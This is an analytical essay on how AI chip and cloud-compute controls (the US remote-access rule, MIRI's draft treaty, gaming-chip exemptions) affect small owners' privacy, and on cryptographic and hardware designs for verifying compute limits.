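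Egan and Heim argued that controlling rentals can be more precise than controlling sales. A government cannot easily take back a chip it has allowed a company to buy, but a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time. An oppressive government could abuse this by ordering a local provider to suspend an opposition group the day before an election. A high threshold gives such a group some protection from the scheme, though not from a government willing to act outside it.

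The Commerce Department proposed a much broader duty in January 2024. US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities, however little they rented, and collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks had no minimum because their main targets were hackers, who may need only one cheap server for a few hours. That is a reasonable argument for checking small customers, but it is unrelated to AI chips.

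The 2024 proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. Its AI reporting duty was based on President Biden's order on AI, which has been revoked. But the identity checks were based on a separate order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still return to them.

| | Egan and Heim's proposal | Commerce's 2024 proposal | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Academic proposal | Apparently never final | In force since 19 November 2026 |
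| What brings a customer into it | Amount of computing power | Being foreign | Headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country |
| Minimum size | High, and adjustable | None for identity checks | 12 million TPP for a data centre's customers together |
| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Reports on some large training runs | Licence applications |

Egan and Heim's version is the best of these for small users. A provider can see how much computing power each customer rents without asking who they are, so it needs to identify only those who exceed the threshold. The other two versions depend first on where the customer is from, which a provider can learn only by asking. Under the 2024 proposal, even American customers might therefore have to prove that they are not foreign.

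Egan and Heim's approach would not do everything BIS wants, however. A Chinese developer could rent through 20 subsidiaries, each staying just below the limit. To detect this, the provider would have to find out whether the subsidiaries had the same owner, which would bring back some of the ownership checks. The provider could limit those checks to customers whose rentals looked connected, for example because they shared a payment account or started and stopped at the same time.

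### Sorting customers by headquarters

The security case for treating Chinese companies differently is that the United States already does so when it sells chips. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones and says that computing power on this scale could help a hostile state develop weapons, steal algorithms and conduct cyber-espionage. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". If that is the policy, it makes little sense to let Chinese companies rent the same chips by the hour.

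Checking a customer's ultimate parent is also more effective than checking its address. BIS noted in 2025 that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a company registered in Singapore belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company owned by a developer in Shenzhen. A check that stopped at the Singapore registration would miss the developer.

But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of the danger it poses. The rule counts a Chinese maker of medical software towards the total just like a supplier to the Chinese army, although BIS can distinguish between them when it considers a licence. It does not count a Singaporean company that secretly works for the same army but has no Chinese parent. Ownership can also be hard to establish, since a cloud company in Bangkok, for example, has few ways to verify a Cayman Islands shareholder list. Small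 firms will have more trouble documenting their real ownership than determined evaders will have forging papers.

The test is where a company has its headquarters, not its owner's nationality. A Chinese citizen who runs a start-up in Berlin is not a customer from a listed country, and neither is a Chinese student in Toronto. Sales staff may overlook this distinction, because a cloud company loses nothing by questioning a customer with a Chinese surname but could lose its chip supply by missing a Chinese parent company. BIS could discourage such questions by stating that operators should not ask for an individual's nationality, and by accepting a standard declaration of headquarters from small companies.

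Ownership files may be most dangerous for critics of the Chinese government. Morrison Foerster notes that US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. A human-rights group based there might rent chips in Singapore to keep its work away from the Hong Kong police. To apply the US rule, its provider may now need to record who runs the group and where. If the provider also had an office in Hong Kong, the police could demand the file there. The provider only needs to count the group's chips towards the total, so it could keep one entry marking the customer as "listed country" and delete the identity papers after checking them.

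## Treaty proposals and the exemption of consumer chips

The US remote-access rule sorts cloud customers by where their companies are headquartered. A treaty meant for every country could hardly do that, so it would have to exempt people according to which chips they have or how many. AI hardware researchers Onni Aarne and James Petrie would exempt gaming chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI, would exempt anyone with no more computing power than 16 H100s. Peter Barnett of MIRI suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and letting them rent instead.

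### Why gaming chips could be left out

In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine AI chips with a built-in security processor that can prove how the chips have been used. An international body would register data-centre chips and inspect a random selection. Gaming chips complicate this because Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data-centre chips, and arguably offer better value. A threshold based on performance alone would therefore cover many people who only play games.

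Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer cards if there were reasonable efforts to limit their usefulness in large clusters and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them.

They expect that intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would soon notice a state or large company using gaming cards in large numbers. Big companies already avoid the cards despite their lower price, partly because Nvidia's software licence forbids using many of them in data centres. A secret buyer would also need such a large share of the cards on sale that the purchases would attract attention.

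Criminals could still buy a few cards and use them to run or adapt a model. Aarne and Petrie consider this a minor threat as long as the criminals cannot get the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful models. That is a big assumption, because the best openly released models that fit on one gaming card were a year or less behind the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A treaty would have to restrict the release of new weights for this part of the argument to hold.

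The last reason given for exempting consumer chips is that people already own too many gaming cards for any government to realistically recall, so tracking new ones would do little to stop anyone who needs only a few. This holds even if criminals could do harm with those few cards. It is a good reason not to start a register of gamers, although it will weaken as old cards wear out and new ones become much faster.

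### How many cards a stockpiler could get

Aarne and Petrie base their claim that there are too few gaming cards to stockpile on *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The study's results are less reassuring than Aarne and Petrie suggest. It simulated what well-funded Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 and found that they could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards. Better enforcement would cut the number to about a third.

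IAPS estimated that such a stockpile would not keep up with the most advanced AI, but could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A treaty that covers only the most advanced models could allow such a stockpile, but MIRI's draft could not, because it would ban even training runs a tenth the size of GPT-4's or smaller. The study concerned a national effort lasting years, which other countries' spies would be looking for, so it does not show that a private group could do the same.

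Manufacturers could make stockpiling less attractive. IAPS suggests cancelling the warranty on gaming cards used in data centres and designing gaming chips to differ more clearly from data-centre chips. Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. But Chinese workshops reportedly add memory to gaming cards and refit them for data-centre use, so a determined buyer can undo some of these limits.

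Aarne and Petrie point to games consoles, which make it hard to run software that the manufacturer has not approved. They suggest a small tax on chips that can run any software, or on high-bandwidth networking. The chip tax would raise prices for people who run AI models at home to keep their questions private, because they need a card that accepts any software. A networking tax would barely affect them, since they have little use for fast links between large numbers of cards.

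### The 16-chip limit

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². To enforce these limits, it would require clusters more powerful than 16 H100s to be in declared facilities that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and says that a single H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

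The number 16 comes from how long a small cluster would take to break the rules. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a training job might achieve 40 per cent of that:

16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

At this speed, 10²² operations take about 18 days and 10²⁴ take about five years. MIRI's calculation gives 7.3 days and two years because it assumes 50 per cent efficiency and 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. Few people would run an illegal job that long, but a patient group could.

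A limit of 64 H100s would spare more university laboratories, but it would shorten the five years to 15 months. MIRI has also considered a lower limit of eight. It expects that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, so a lower limit would apply to more honest owners without necessarily catching more evaders.

### What counts as 16 H100s

A cluster exceeds the limit if it has more than 253,184 TPP of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its chips. MIRI added the memory test to make it harder to train a model across many small sites. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a cluster could have only nine H200s. *Article II*, another version of the definition, counts computing power alone and would allow 16. A standard server with eight B200s exceeds the limit under either version.

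The draft treaty defines AI chips broadly enough to include graphics processors, so gaming cards also count toward its limit. An RTX 4090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,285, so a household could have up to 47 of them without exceeding the limit.

The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second or work on the same job. It does not mention who owns them. Taken literally, this would make a student residence with 48 gamers a covered cluster, since 48 × 5,285 = 253,680. MIRI says its thresholds should exclude most household and personal use, so it presumably does not intend this. A final treaty should count unconnected owners' chips separately.

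### Duties above the limit

Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location and connections, and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

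Monitoring would also cover what the chips do. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power readings and remote switches to disable the chips. Inspectors could also rerun a declared job to check that the operator had described it accurately. The information would go to a technical body under a council whose first two members would be the United States and China.

A university laboratory with 24 H100s would have the same basic duties as a company with 100,000. The draft allows inspectors to adapt their methods to a site's sensitivity, but this provision is intended for national security concerns, not for small sites. For smaller clusters, MIRI says it may be necessary to move the chips into a larger data centre and let the owner use them remotely.

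MIRI also describes a gradual version that would start with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and later extend to those above 10,000. Inspectors could first gain experience at sites that are easy to find and have staff to work with them, but smaller operators would have time to hide their chips.

### Gaps in the protection below the limit

People below the limit could keep their chips at home without declaring them, but they would not be allowed to link them with other people's chips to form a larger cluster, move them to avoid monitoring, or use them for banned training. The researcher with four H100s, a quarter of the limit, would seem to be well protected.

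However, the duty to report a training run depends on the size of the run, not the size of the cluster. Four H100s would reach 10²² operations after about 72 days at 40 per cent efficiency. The researcher would have to report such a run before starting it, give officials supervised access to all the training data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors "physically present at the training facility", here the researcher's home. If the data included interviews with Chinese dissidents, the researcher could not safely comply. Since nobody monitors the four chips, the rule would mostly burden people honest enough to report themselves. MIRI could fix this by raising the reporting threshold for runs on small clusters.

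MIRI's draft treaty also raises a problem with new chips, because even the sale of a single card could leave a record. The treaty would have authorities track every new AI chip until someone installs it in a declared cluster. It would also forbid sales that the technical body has not authorised and tracked, though sales within member states would normally get approval. MIRI leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt gaming cards sold in shops.

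The head of the technical body could also lower the limit immediately for security reasons, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would avoid the IAEA's difficulty in tightening its exemption for states with little nuclear material. But a small company with 12 H100s could suddenly lose its exemption, and would need a grace period to declare its chips without penalty.

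### Renting instead of owning

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, asks what could make its regime impossible to introduce later. One danger is that chips spread to too many owners. Even if only a small share of chips is untracked, that may be enough for a large training run. He thinks widespread distribution might be effectively irreversible, whereas a government that keeps chips in large data centres can still decide later whether to restrict them.

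Koopmanschap and Barten count about 3.36 million advanced AI chips held by smaller companies and unknown owners. Inspectors would have to find 840,000 owners if each held four of these chips, but only 336 sites if the chips were in data centres of 10,000.

The drawback for users is that their work moves to someone else's machine. Police who want to know what a researcher does on a home server must first learn that it exists and then usually go to the researcher's home. If the researcher rents chips instead, the provider already has a name, a means of payment and a record of when the chips were in use. It also controls the machine and may be able to copy the files on it. The police can order the provider to hand over what it has, and the researcher may never find out. If the data centre is abroad, the government there can do the same.

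Renting computing power gives people some protection from corrupt officials, because there is no expensive equipment at home to seize and no unusual electricity bill to attract attention. A Venezuelan researcher might well be safer renting from a provider in another country than keeping four H100s at home. The danger is in making renting the only option, because someone who distrusts every available provider would then have no alternative. Hardware that hides a customer's work from the provider would help, but the provider would still know who the customer was.

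Barnett does not specify how few chips a buyer must want to count as small. If the restriction applied to anyone who wanted fewer than 1,000 chips, it would cover most universities and hospitals, including those that keep patients' records on their own computers for legal reasons. A government could instead let identifiable institutions buy chips and restrict only sales to buyers it could not easily find again. That would still let it count most chips, but individuals would lose the most.

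The proposals would treat some typical owners as follows:

| Owner | Aarne and Petrie | MIRI's draft | *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family with one gaming card | Exempt | No need to declare it | Probably unaffected |
| Researcher with four H100s | Probably registered, with a chance of inspection | No need to declare them, but long training runs need approval | Would probably have to rent instead |
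| University laboratory with 24 H100s | Probably registered, with a chance of inspection | Chips in a monitored facility | Might have to rent instead |
| Company with 5,000 gaming cards in one building | Exempt by type, but a stockpile that sellers should have prevented | Chips in a monitored facility | Not specified |

### When less computing power is enough

All exemptions for small holders assume that a small amount of computing power cannot do much harm, which becomes less true every year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gave the example of a science exam on which an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question.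 Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a much faster fall than the average.

These figures measure the price of running a model, while the treaty limits concern training. Prices also fall because providers compete and chips improve. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a smaller fall, of 5 to 10 times a year, and attributed part of it to those causes. For training, MIRI's draft uses an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold a year. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The highest comes from a forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, and some replies object that it is too high. Thirteenfold is within this range, but nobody has shown that it is right for training.

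The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today:

| | Needs fall 3-fold a year | 13-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| After one year | 20 months | 4.6 months | 1 month |
| After two years | 6.6 months | 11 days | 12 hours |
| After three years | 2.2 months | 20 hours | 12 minutes |

To keep the original five years of protection, MIRI's limit would have to fall at the same rate. Even if it fell only threefold a year, the limit would be about 5.3 H100s after one year and 1.8 after two. The researcher with four H100s would lose the exemption early in the second year, and the gamer with one RTX 4090 would lose it after about three and a half years. If the limit fell 13-fold a year, the gamer would lose the exemption after about 18 months.

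MIRI warns in its draft that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. To avoid this, the draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The draft would therefore protect the privacy of people who own small numbers of chips partly by reducing the privacy of AI researchers. MIRI puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, far fewer than the world's gamers, but monitoring them would be much more intrusive than recording a chip sale. The exemption would also depend on the restrictions working, because if researchers in one country continued in secret, it would become dangerous everywhere.

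Aarne and Petrie see less need to lower the limits because the advances that help someone with one card also help companies with 100,000 chips, so the most powerful models will still come from large data centres. Those companies could use their models to develop defences against what weaker models can do. This argument is good if the danger comes from being ahead, as in a military race, but less convincing if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability. If a model that can help design a biological weapon eventually runs on a gaming card, a better model in a data centre may help produce vaccines, but people could fall ill before the vaccines are ready.

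Moving small users to the cloud postpones the problem, because a provider can watch for dangerous work even when that work needs only one chip. But the provider would have to inspect what small customers run, which a size limit was supposed to make unnecessary. Nor would the move cover the gaming cards already in people's homes. Barnett accepts that controlling AI through chips would probably become infeasible if a single gaming card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A register of small owners would then have little value too, since it would list a huge number of harmless people and miss anyone who had bought a card earlier.

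### Pooling exempt chips

Pooling is already possible at today's efficiency. If a company put 5,000 RTX 4090s in a warehouse, they would have the nominal computing power of about 1,670 H100s, and at 40 per cent efficiency they could complete 10²⁴ operations in 17 days. In practice they would take longer, because gaming cards are harder to link. The cards would draw about 2.3 megawatts, less than a quarter of the power at which satellites reliably spot a data centre.

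This warehouse would be illegal under MIRI's draft unless the company declared it, but an exemption for all gaming cards would allow it until somebody added a rule against stockpiling. An exemption for consumer chips should therefore have a quantity limit. A high limit, such as 50 cards per owner, would exempt almost every gamer but clearly not the warehouse.

Evaders could also spread their chips over many places. For example, 100 people with 16 H100s each could use all 1,600 chips to work on the same model. Even if slow internet connections cut efficiency to a tenth of normal, they could finish 10²⁴ operations in about six months. The draft forbids this and would restrict research into better ways of doing it, but inspectors would not be monitoring any of the 100 sites.

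Aarne and Petrie think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a model that is very powerful for its time across many home computers. Barnett is less confident, because leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on training over long distances. Both views may be right, since a pool of home computers can pass a fixed treaty limit even as it falls further behind the best data centres.

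If such training did become practical, Barnett lists several possible responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as MIRI's draft already does, or make the permitted clusters smaller. Intelligence agencies could look for the people involved. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns in the data their customers send. This last option would be the worst for privacy because it would extend monitoring from chip owners to everybody with an internet connection, whereas a memory limit affects only people who own a lot of hardware.

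### The sales records each exemption needs

To prevent stockpiling, Aarne and Petrie suggest asking distributors of gaming chips to document that a random sample went to ordinary consumers. This could reveal very little about customers, because the auditor would not need the names of those outside the sample. As in Shavit's audits, a few dozen random checks would almost certainly expose a stockpiler who had bought a tenth of a distributor's cards.

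The distributor, however, cannot know in advance which sales the auditor will pick, so it would need evidence about all of them, including those made by shops it supplies. Shops would then have to identify people who now pay cash for a single card. A better rule would let shops sell up to five cards without taking a name and require a record only for larger purchases. A stockpiler could send a different person to buy each batch, but collecting 5,000 cards would take 1,000 visits, and some of the buyers or shop assistants would probably tell someone.

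Under MIRI's draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. Its commentary refers to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. This threshold is too low for families, since three RTX 4090s bought together would just exceed it, at 15,855 TPP against 15,824. It is also easy to evade by buying H100s one at a time from different shops. Raising it to four H100-equivalents would leave out most private purchases, and dealers could keep the records of larger ones until an investigator needed them. The draft's article on chip clusters does not specify how long authorities may keep sales data or whether they may use it for other purposes, and small owners would need rules on both.

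Replacing small sales with cloud access would require the fewest records of private buyers, because fewer of them would own chips. Sellers would still have to check that each customer was large enough to buy and not a front for someone else. Small users would leave a continuing record of rentals instead of a single record of a purchase. Cloud providers could limit that record by deleting usage data once the customer had paid, unless a law required them to keep it.

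Second-hand chips would weaken all of these schemes. Large operators replace their chips every few years, and the old ones are still useful to someone who needs only a few. If nobody recorded resales, small buyers and smugglers could bypass the limits on new sales by buying these old chips. A treaty could require large operators to report who buys their old chips in bulk. It could exempt later sales of a few chips between private owners, which would be the hardest to police and whose records would reveal the most about individuals.

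## Chips designed to disclose less

An inspector who uses sales records to check whether someone owns more than 16 H100s has to learn how many they own, and usually their name and address. Cryptographers and chip designers have worked on ways to show the inspector whether someone is over the limit while revealing very little else.

To compare them, suppose a researcher with four H100s, a start-up with five and a university laboratory with six connect their chips for one training job. Under a rule like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s undeclared, they don't have to declare their 15 chips. If the laboratory buys three more, the total rises to 18 and exceeds the limit. The inspector needs to know whether the total is above 16, but not how many chips each participant has.

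### A ledger of sealed entries

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The holder publishes a code calculated from an entry, such as "6 chips, Porto". Nobody can read the entry from the code, and the holder cannot later claim that the envelope contained something else. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a code of fixed length and is impractical to reverse:

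code = hash(secret random number, entry)

Without the random number, anyone could calculate the codes for "1 chip, Porto", "2 chips, Porto" and so on, and see which one the laboratory had published.

An inspector later asks the holder to open a few entries. The holder reveals each one with its random number, and the inspector recalculates the code. The selection has to be random, as in Shavit's audits, but each side may suspect the other of rigging it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a method in which neither side chooses the entries. The holder first sends its codes to several independent servers, which record when they arrived. A public network issues a new random number every few seconds, and one issued after the codes arrived determines which entries the holder must open. Any selected entry that the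 holder does not open counts as a failure.

A dishonest holder could still register several versions of the list and publish only one whose draw exposes no false entries. If 10 of 1,000 entries are false and the draw opens 100, the holder has a 35 per cent chance of escaping detection with one attempt and 88 per cent with five. To prevent this, the servers accept only one list under a name agreed in advance, which works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

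*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a ledger for two rival states. Each time a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner seals the date, place, status and other details separately and sends the other state one code that covers them all. The other state can later ask to see a single detail. The same method could let a chip inspector see which country a chip is in without seeing its owner's name. Every entry passes through both an American and a Russian hash function, so a forger would have to break both.

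Opened entries can reveal part of what the sealed ones contain. If an entry shows that a warhead underwent maintenance at a site, the entry before it probably names the same site. In a chip ledger with one code per chip, anyone could also count the 15 codes and learn how many chips the three holders have in total. Using one code per holder would hide the number of chips, but a new code that appears the day after a delivery to the laboratory would be easy to link to the laboratory. Holders could publish empty entries at regular intervals to disguise the real ones.

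The inspector does not have to trust the holder to choose a fair sample, but cannot tell from the ledger whether an entry is missing. Perry expects the United States and Russia to keep accurate warhead inventories for their own safety, whereas a smuggler has no such reason to list chips. Inspectors would have to compare the ledger with factory or sales records, which brings back some of the tracking. Karamuk and colleagues have working software, and Perry's team showed a prototype of the warhead ledger to the US State Department in 2023, but neither system tracks chips.

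### Proving a total without revealing it

Opening the laboratory's entry would still reveal its six chips. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the inspector that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. To prove a total, the holders need seals that the inspector can add together. *SilentLedger* (2025) uses one such seal, the Pedersen commitment:

C = vG + rH

Here *v* is the sealed number and *r* is a secret random number. G and H are public values, chosen so that nobody can work back from C to *v*. In the example, the seals are:

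| Holder | Seal |
|---|---|
| Researcher | 4G + r₁H |
| Start-up | 5G + r₂H |
| Laboratory | 6G + r₃H |
| Sum | 15G + (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)H |

The inspector sees only the finished value of each seal and can add the three values without learning that the result contains 15. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) uses the same property to prove that an institution is not spending more than it has.

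The holders now prove that 16 minus the sealed total is not negative. In this case the remainder is 1, or 00001 in binary. They seal each of the five digits separately and prove that every digit *d* satisfies:

d × (d − 1) = 0

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation, the test described in *BLS-MT-ZKP* (2024). The holders also prove that the digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the remainder. Five binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 31. With 18 chips the remainder would be −2, so the holders could not produce a valid proof. Each holder must also prove that its own number is not negative. Otherwise, the laboratory could seal −9 to cancel out its partners' chips.

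Whoever makes the proof has to know the total and the combined random number. If the start-up collects its partners' figures to work these out, it learns what they own. The three could instead use secure multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result from inputs that each party keeps secret, but this is more complicated.

Even a yes reveals to the start-up that its partners have no more than 11 chips between them. An inspector who can choose the limit can find the exact number by asking repeatedly. Suppose the inspector knows that the laboratory has between 0 and 15 chips and asks whether it has at most 7, then 3, then 5, then 6. If the answers are yes, no, no and yes, it has 6. A treaty would therefore have to fix the limit and restrict how often inspectors may ask.

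The proof also does not show that the sealed numbers are true. The laboratory could seal the number six and hide three more chips. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes a similar weakness when companies prove their financial reserves, because stronger privacy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a missing account. The companies can also move the assets immediately after the proof. A chipmaker could sign each buyer's chip count at the time of sale, but inspectors would have to trust the chipmaker and find out about resales.

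Some proof systems, including the one in Perry's prototype, require a trusted setup, and anyone who kept the secret values from it could forge proofs. Bulletproofs, the method in *BLS-MT-ZKP*, doesn't need one. The cryptocurrency Zcash already uses zero-knowledge proofs on a large scale, but using them to count AI chips is still only an idea.

### Checks on the chip

A chip could supply the numbers itself, so that inspectors did not have to rely on its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that can encrypt and sign data. For the three holders, a check could work as follows:

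1. The inspector sends a new random number and asks whether the cluster has 16 chips or fewer.
2. The guarantee processors identify each other over the cluster's own connections and count the chips.
3. One of them signs "pass" or "fail" together with the random number.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the chipmaker's list of keys.

The random number stops the holders from reusing an old pass. The same hardware could certify that training a model took fewer than a set number of operations, without revealing the exact count.

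Like a reply to a location ping, the signature identifies the chip, and therefore the buyer if a registry links chips to buyers. The chipmaker could hide which chip signed by giving thousands of chips the same key, but anyone who extracted the key from one chip could then forge replies for all of them.

The owner has to trust that the guarantee processor sends out nothing more than a pass, and the inspector has to trust that the owner hasn't altered it. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, pointed out that the H100 already had a protected area for confidential computing, but this could not withstand an attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure mechanisms on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. Some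 of the parts are in use, but the complete design is only a proposal, which Al Ramiah and colleagues call "conceptual".

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. They cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. Their device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, and would send the inspector hashes of the traffic. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator could confirm that it contains only hashes.

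The inspector would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would re-run the work and check whether the results match. The inspector would not see the data. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that re-running work requires access to the operator's code and could be hard to secure.

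The larger privacy problem is that the operator would have to store all the hashed traffic, including customers' questions to a chatbot and the answers, for as long as the agreement required. The local police could seize that archive, so a design that hides data from foreign inspectors could expose customers to their own government. A short storage period would reduce the danger but give inspectors less time to request data. Someone would also have to watch the building for hidden connections. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

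### Limits that apply only to large clusters

Training a very large model usually takes many chips that exchange data quickly. A mechanism can therefore limit how many chips connect without affecting small groups. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a fixed set, the chips have fast connections to each other and very slow ones to anything outside the set. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect and refuses the connection once the cluster reaches the limit. An authority can change the cap with a signed instruction.

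With a cap of 16, the three holders' 15 chips would connect normally. When the laboratory added three more, one would connect and the other two would not. Nobody would have to file a report, and the inspector would not need to know that the three holders existed. A company that applied for a cap of 20,000 would disclose its plans to the authority, but a researcher with four chips would never have to apply.

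| Design | What the inspector learns about 15 chips | What changes with 18 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed ledger | The contents of any entry the holders open | The excess shows only if they open enough entries |
| Threshold proof | The total is 16 or less | The holders cannot produce a proof |
| On-chip check | "Pass", and which chip signed it | "Fail" |
| Cluster cap | Nothing | Still nothing, but two chips cannot connect |

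The cap is thus the most private of the four for small holders, but evaders have several ways around it. They could pass data between chips through the servers' ordinary processors, though more slowly, or tamper with just a few chips and use them to carry training updates between supposedly separate clusters. Slow connections are also becoming less of an obstacle to training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A cap also does not restrict the use of thousands of unconnected chips that each run a chatbot.

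A cap requires trust in the chipmaker and in whoever signs the instructions. Chips with such built-in limits do not exist yet, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as speculative. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a cap could work by encrypting the traffic between chips and controlling who gets the keys. The H100 has the hardware to encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor, but would probably need more hardware to encrypt its fast links to other chips.

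### Requiring several governments to approve changes

Chips need software updates to fix faults and change limits, and whoever approves an update can change what a chip does. A government with sole control over updates could lower the cap from 16 chips to one, or make the chip send a copy of its memory instead of a pass-or-fail reply.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which also argues for exempting gaming chips, proposes a safeguard in which every update to a chip's rules must be signed by all of a small group of major states or blocs. Chips would reject any update missing a signature. Each update would expire, for example after three months, so that owners could not keep using old rules. To stop one state from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update, a majority could extend the current one.

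Requiring several parties to approve extensions creates other opportunities for abuse. If an extension needed approval from two of three parties, any two could refuse together and demand concessions from the third. Two could also publicly agree to a stricter update while secretly extending the old one for their own data centres.

A licence to operate a chip should not need every state's signature, because any one state could then turn the chip off by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so a chip would stop working only if all of them refused. An opposition newspaper could then get its licence from a foreign government, but a smuggler could also get one from a friendly government. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve a chip's use. Its design requires the chip to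 send out about 10 kilobytes of data, which may worry the owners of data centres isolated from the internet.

Signatures on updates do not protect against a flaw that the designer hid in the hardware. To guard against such a flaw, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The warhead ledger uses two hash functions on the same logic. Using two processors would cost more, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around them, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

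For small owners, the most useful of Aarne and Petrie's ideas is a guarantee that no update could remove: a chip would run any workload if it could confirm that it was in a small cluster with slow outside connections. This would protect the researcher with four H100s even if every approving government agreed on an abusive rule. But Aarne and Petrie expect the guarantee to be very hard to build into early versions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, there is also no prototype of multi-party control over training runs.

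### Ball's objection and the Clipper chip

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, thinks it would be dangerous to build a mechanism into American chips that looks for malicious uses by examining what the chips are computing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) calls this at the very least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI computing on those chips. As evidence, Ball cites Chinese hackers who got into American telephone networks partly through wiretapping systems that US law had required. Ball adds that the mechanism could push users into an underground market.

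An older example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting government agencies listen in. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. With each call, the chip sent a block of data from which the government could recover the key to that call. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the check failed.

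In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this check was too short. With only 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible checksums, a caller could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would be useless to the government. Clipper chips never came into wide use, which O'Gara and colleagues attribute to privacy concerns and weaknesses in the technology.

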